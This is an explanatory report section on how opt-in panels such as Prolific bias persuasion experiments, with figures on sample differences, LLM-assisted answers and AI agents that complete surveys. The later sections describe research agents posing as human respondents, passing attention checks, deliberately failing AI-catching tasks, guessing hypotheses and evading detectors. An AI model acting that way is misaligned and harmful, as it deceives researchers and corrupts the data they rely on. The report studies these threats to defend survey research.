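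Experiments with only brief contact could overstate or understate an AI's effects. Jones and colleagues found that reliance was high from the first conversation and fell only when people learned of errors, so a single session may exaggerate reliance if ordinary users eventually discover some of the AI's mistakes. A single session may also miss attachment that takes time to grow. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 Prolific members talk with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. People's views of its competence and usefulness, and their sense of closeness to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

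Even those five days differed from ordinary use. The researchers set each day's topic, paid $20 an hour plus $4 for finishing, and excluded anyone who missed a session. The people who remained may therefore have been mainly those who were comfortable with the chatbot.

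## Who takes part, and whether they write their own answers

People who finish five daily sessions with a chatbot are unusual even among Prolific's members, who themselves differ from the public. One measure of that difference comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, which covers Americans' views on AI systems that might have feelings. In November and December 2024, 1,510 US adults from Prolific's quota option and 1,099 from Ipsos and other survey panels answered the same questions.

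| | Prolific | Ipsos and other panels |
|---|---|---|
| Had conversed with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Had no experience of robots or AI | 16% | 48% |
| Had not finished high school | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Had no religion, or were agnostic or atheist | 36% | 22% |
| Believed that sentient AI already exists | 11% | 17% |
| Supported a ban on developing sentient AI | 57% | 66% |

Answers differed by a statistically significant amount on 82% of the questions, even though the researchers had weighted both samples to match the census. With samples this large, a gap of a few points can be significant, so many of the differences may be small.

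The traits that the researchers measured, including age, income, politics and contact with AI, explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI between Prolific members and the other sample. Based on these traits, Prolific members should have seen more threat from AI than the other sample did, but they saw less. Researchers therefore can't expect to fix a Prolific sample by giving more weight to members who rarely use AI.

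The comparison sample's quotas also covered education and income, but its members had joined online panels too, so its figure of 66% public support for the ban is an estimate that may be wrong. AI use has grown a great deal since 2024, and the gap in experience may have narrowed as more of the public has tried a chatbot.

### Why a biased average need not bias a treatment effect

Suppose that Prolific members rate a policy 9 points lower than the public does, and that an argument for it raises everyone's rating by 8 points. On Prolific, the control group averages 57 and the group shown the argument averages 65. Among the public, the averages would be 66 and 74. Both Prolific averages are 9 points too low, but the treatment effect is 8 points in both populations because subtracting one average from the other cancels the error.

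The effect is biased only if Prolific members differ from the public in some trait that also changes how far people move. Say that an argument moves people who have talked to an AI by 6 pp and everyone else by 10 pp. With the shares from the 2024 survey, the average effects would be:

- Prolific: 0.64 × 6 + 0.36 × 10 = 7.4 pp
- Ipsos and other panels: 0.29 × 6 + 0.71 × 10 = 8.8 pp

The bias is the difference in how common the trait is multiplied by the difference in effects between the two groups, or 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 percentage points. Even a very large difference in who takes part causes limited bias here, though it would cause more if the argument worked on only one of the two groups.

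Political scientists have tested this by running the same experiments on opt-in samples and on nationally representative ones. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, examined 27 such pairs of studies with 101,745 participants. Earlier work had found that average effects were usually similar in both kinds of sample, and their analysis suggests this is because most effects varied little between subgroups. The opt-in participants came mainly from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The experiments also predate chatbots like ChatGPT, and experience with AI could matter more when the persuader is an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI beat experts in nearly every subgroup of Prolific members is more relevant to AI persuasion.

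This protection applies only to differences between randomly assigned groups. Many of the figures on reliance are averages, such as the 75.6% of people who said they had followed an AI's personal advice, or the 39% of wrong advice that car buyers overrode. If Prolific members trust chatbots more than other people do, that extra trust biases these averages in full, but it has less effect on the difference between two ways of displaying the same advice.

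### Answers written with an LLM

Opt-in recruitment also gives people an opportunity to answer with AI. *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) argues that the threat from AI use is much greater when respondents can volunteer than when researchers select them in advance. Participants may write answers with a language model's help (LLM-assisted responses), or software may complete the whole study in their place (AI agent respondents).

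Most persuasion experiments measure opinions with a rating scale, so a participant who pastes a chatbot's words into the conversation may still give an honest rating. Secret chatbot use is a bigger problem when researchers compare AI with unaided people. If some of the ordinary Prolific users who served as human persuaders had secretly consulted a chatbot, the AI's measured lead over them would probably be too small.

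The high estimates of LLM assistance are old. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 168 Prolific members to summarise medical abstracts in at least 100 words (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). A classifier trained on human and AI summaries attributed 33% to 35% of the participants' summaries to an LLM, depending on the method of counting. The researchers chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for an LLM, so the figure does not estimate LLM use in ordinary questionnaires. In a second study, with 720 people, directly asking participants not to use LLMs and also showing the abstract as an image cut the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%.

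Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that about a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. This figure includes people who had done so only once, so it doesn't measure the share of answers written with these tools.

More recent evidence from an ordinary survey suggests a lower rate of AI use on Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short questionnaire about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, people who pasted something for every open question, and people who admitted using AI.

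| Platform and version | Participants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |

The difference between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but the differences within Prolific could be. The 8% is four people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 19%, and finding nobody among the 50 who were asked not to use AI is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The request is still worth making because it is easy to add. Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is less useful, since every Prolific participant denied it, including those whom Xu and Malkin had flagged.

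Rilla, Werner and colleagues describe a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some of those answers clearly came from an LLM, but other participants may have copied a word to look it up or pasted an answer they had drafted elsewhere. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) incorrectly presents this figure as "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), words the claim correctly.

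In the main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked copying and pasting and added tests for bots. They found that 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, but this figure doesn't measure LLM use, because it includes innocent attempts and misses anyone who photographed the screen or retyped a chatbot's answer. The researchers also found identical nonsensical answers even among people who had passed every test.

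Prolific introduced a check for LLM-assisted text in May 2025. It tracks more than 15 behaviours, such as pasting and switching tabs, and works with studies built in Qualtrics, a common survey program. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), an article by one of Prolific's researchers, reports that 98.7% of the responses flagged in the company's tests were AI-assisted, and that the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest responses. The first figure depends on how many participants use an LLM. If 10 of 1,000 participants used one and the check caught them all, it would also flag about 6 honest people, and only 63% of its flags would be correct. Researchers who exclude everyone flagged could then lose a few honest participants, which matters little unless one experimental condition encourages more pasting than another.

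### AI agents that complete whole studies

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) that software can pass as a careful human respondent. He gave OpenAI's o4-mini model an invented person's age, income, education and politics, along with a memory of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks designed to catch an AI doing something too hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. He put the cost at about five cents a survey.

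The software could imitate mouse movements and typing errors, but Westwood generated the test answers without this feature to save time. The 99.8% therefore shows that the answers were good enough, but not whether tools that monitor behaviour would have caught the agent. He also did not try to get the agent onto a panel. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that an agent would need an established account and would have to get past a platform's checks in study after study. Two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected it.

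Because Prolific checks identities, their objection is strong against someone who wants to run a thousand fake participants there, but weaker against a real member who passes the checks and then hands the study to an agent. By early 2026 consumer products could take a study this way, though they sometimes refused. In Xu and Malkin's February tests, Gemini refused to take the survey in all 90 attempts. Claude refused in all 30 attempts at the version with instructions to give human answers, and Perplexity completed 7 of 30.

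Andrew Gordon, who wrote the article on authenticity checks, also led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which measured how often agents take part in studies. Prolific has a commercial interest in the result. Among 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms, agents made up 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less of those on every other platform. The agents detected behaved more like scripted bots than like LLMs.

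Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reported that Prolific funded that study. Westwood, who had declined to collaborate on it, pointed to the company's financial stake and said that nobody can verify the findings because Prolific has not let outside researchers use its detector.

Prolific launched the detector, a second authenticity check, in February 2026. Gordon reports that in the company's test, it caught all 125 surveys completed by five different agents and passed every human. Ordinary attention checks caught only 32% of the agents in the same test. The detector's perfect score against five agents is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the detector would do against one built differently. Bradley says researchers get back twice the cost of a response when an AI agent is detected, but this guarantee doesn't help if nobody notices the agent.

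Independent evidence is less precise but broadly agrees about Prolific. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, who are all at universities, tried 12 tests on people they met in person and on known AI agents. They kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did, and counted how many respondents failed at least one.

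| Source of respondents | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

Real people also fail the tests, so these are not rates of AI use, although news reports of the earlier preprint treated them that way. Prolific's 6.0% represents 12 respondents and does not differ significantly from the rate among people tested in person (a difference of 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from about zero to 7.5). Only 1.5% of Prolific's respondents failed the most effective test, which looked for unnatural typing. Some of the 12 may have been people who looked things up or pasted text, which those tested in person could not easily do under supervision.

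These figures would not include an agent that passed every test. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that could evade detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers did not know what the tests were. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew the tests in full, although that designer did not attempt one of the five tests for legal reasons. This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. That is far more than Westwood's five cents, and it suggests that undetectable fraud was unprofitable at the time. Models are quickly getting cheaper, so cost may not deter this kind of fraud for long.

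### How much agents could change a result

If a fraction *c* of the participants in both groups are agents, the measured treatment effect is a weighted average:

observed effect = (1 − *c*) × human effect + *c* × agent effect

AI agents among the participants can make the measured effect of an argument too small or too large. Suppose an argument moves people by 10 percentage points (pp). If 1% of participants are agents whose answers do not change, the measured effect is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 pp. If 5% are agents that shift by 30 pp, it is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11 pp.

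A shift of 30 percentage points is plausible. Westwood had his agent answer a well-known experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that is not a democracy. The agent usually guessed the hypothesis and supported a strike on a non-democracy 34 points more often than one on a democracy, compared with a difference of about 10 points among people. In a second experiment, on welfare, the agent exaggerated the effect by only 3 points, so agents do not always produce what the researcher hopes to find.

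The same formula gives a range for the 9.4 pp effect in the *Science* experiments. Counting every test failure on Prolific as an agent puts the share of agents at 6%. If the agents had not moved, the human effect would be 9.4 / 0.94 = 10.0 pp. If they had moved by 30 pp, it would be (9.4 − 0.06 × 30) / 0.94 = 8.1 pp, so most of the effect remains even under this pessimistic assumption. The 6% share is probably too high for those experiments, which ended in May 2025, before agents that can operate a web browser were widely available, but the experiments of 2026 are more exposed to such agents.

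Careless participants can distort a result as much as AI agents can. Justin Sulik, a psychologist quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform. If 10% of participants answer without reading and so don't change their views, an effect of 10 percentage points shrinks to 9.

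AI agents distort small effects more than large ones. If an argument moves people by 1 percentage point, and 5% of the sample are agents that shift by 30 points, the measured effect would rise to about 2.5 points. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) recommends that researchers check how far contamination could alter their findings, and calculations like this one are a simple way to do that.

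The formula assumes that agents are equally common in both groups. Random assignment makes that likely at the start, but agents may drop out of one group more than the other, for example because they can't manage a long conversation. Suppose agents end up as 1% of the persuasion group and 5% of the control group, and always answer 80 while people average 50. They would raise the persuasion group's average by 0.3 points and the control group's by 1.5, so the experiment would underestimate the effect by 1.2 points.
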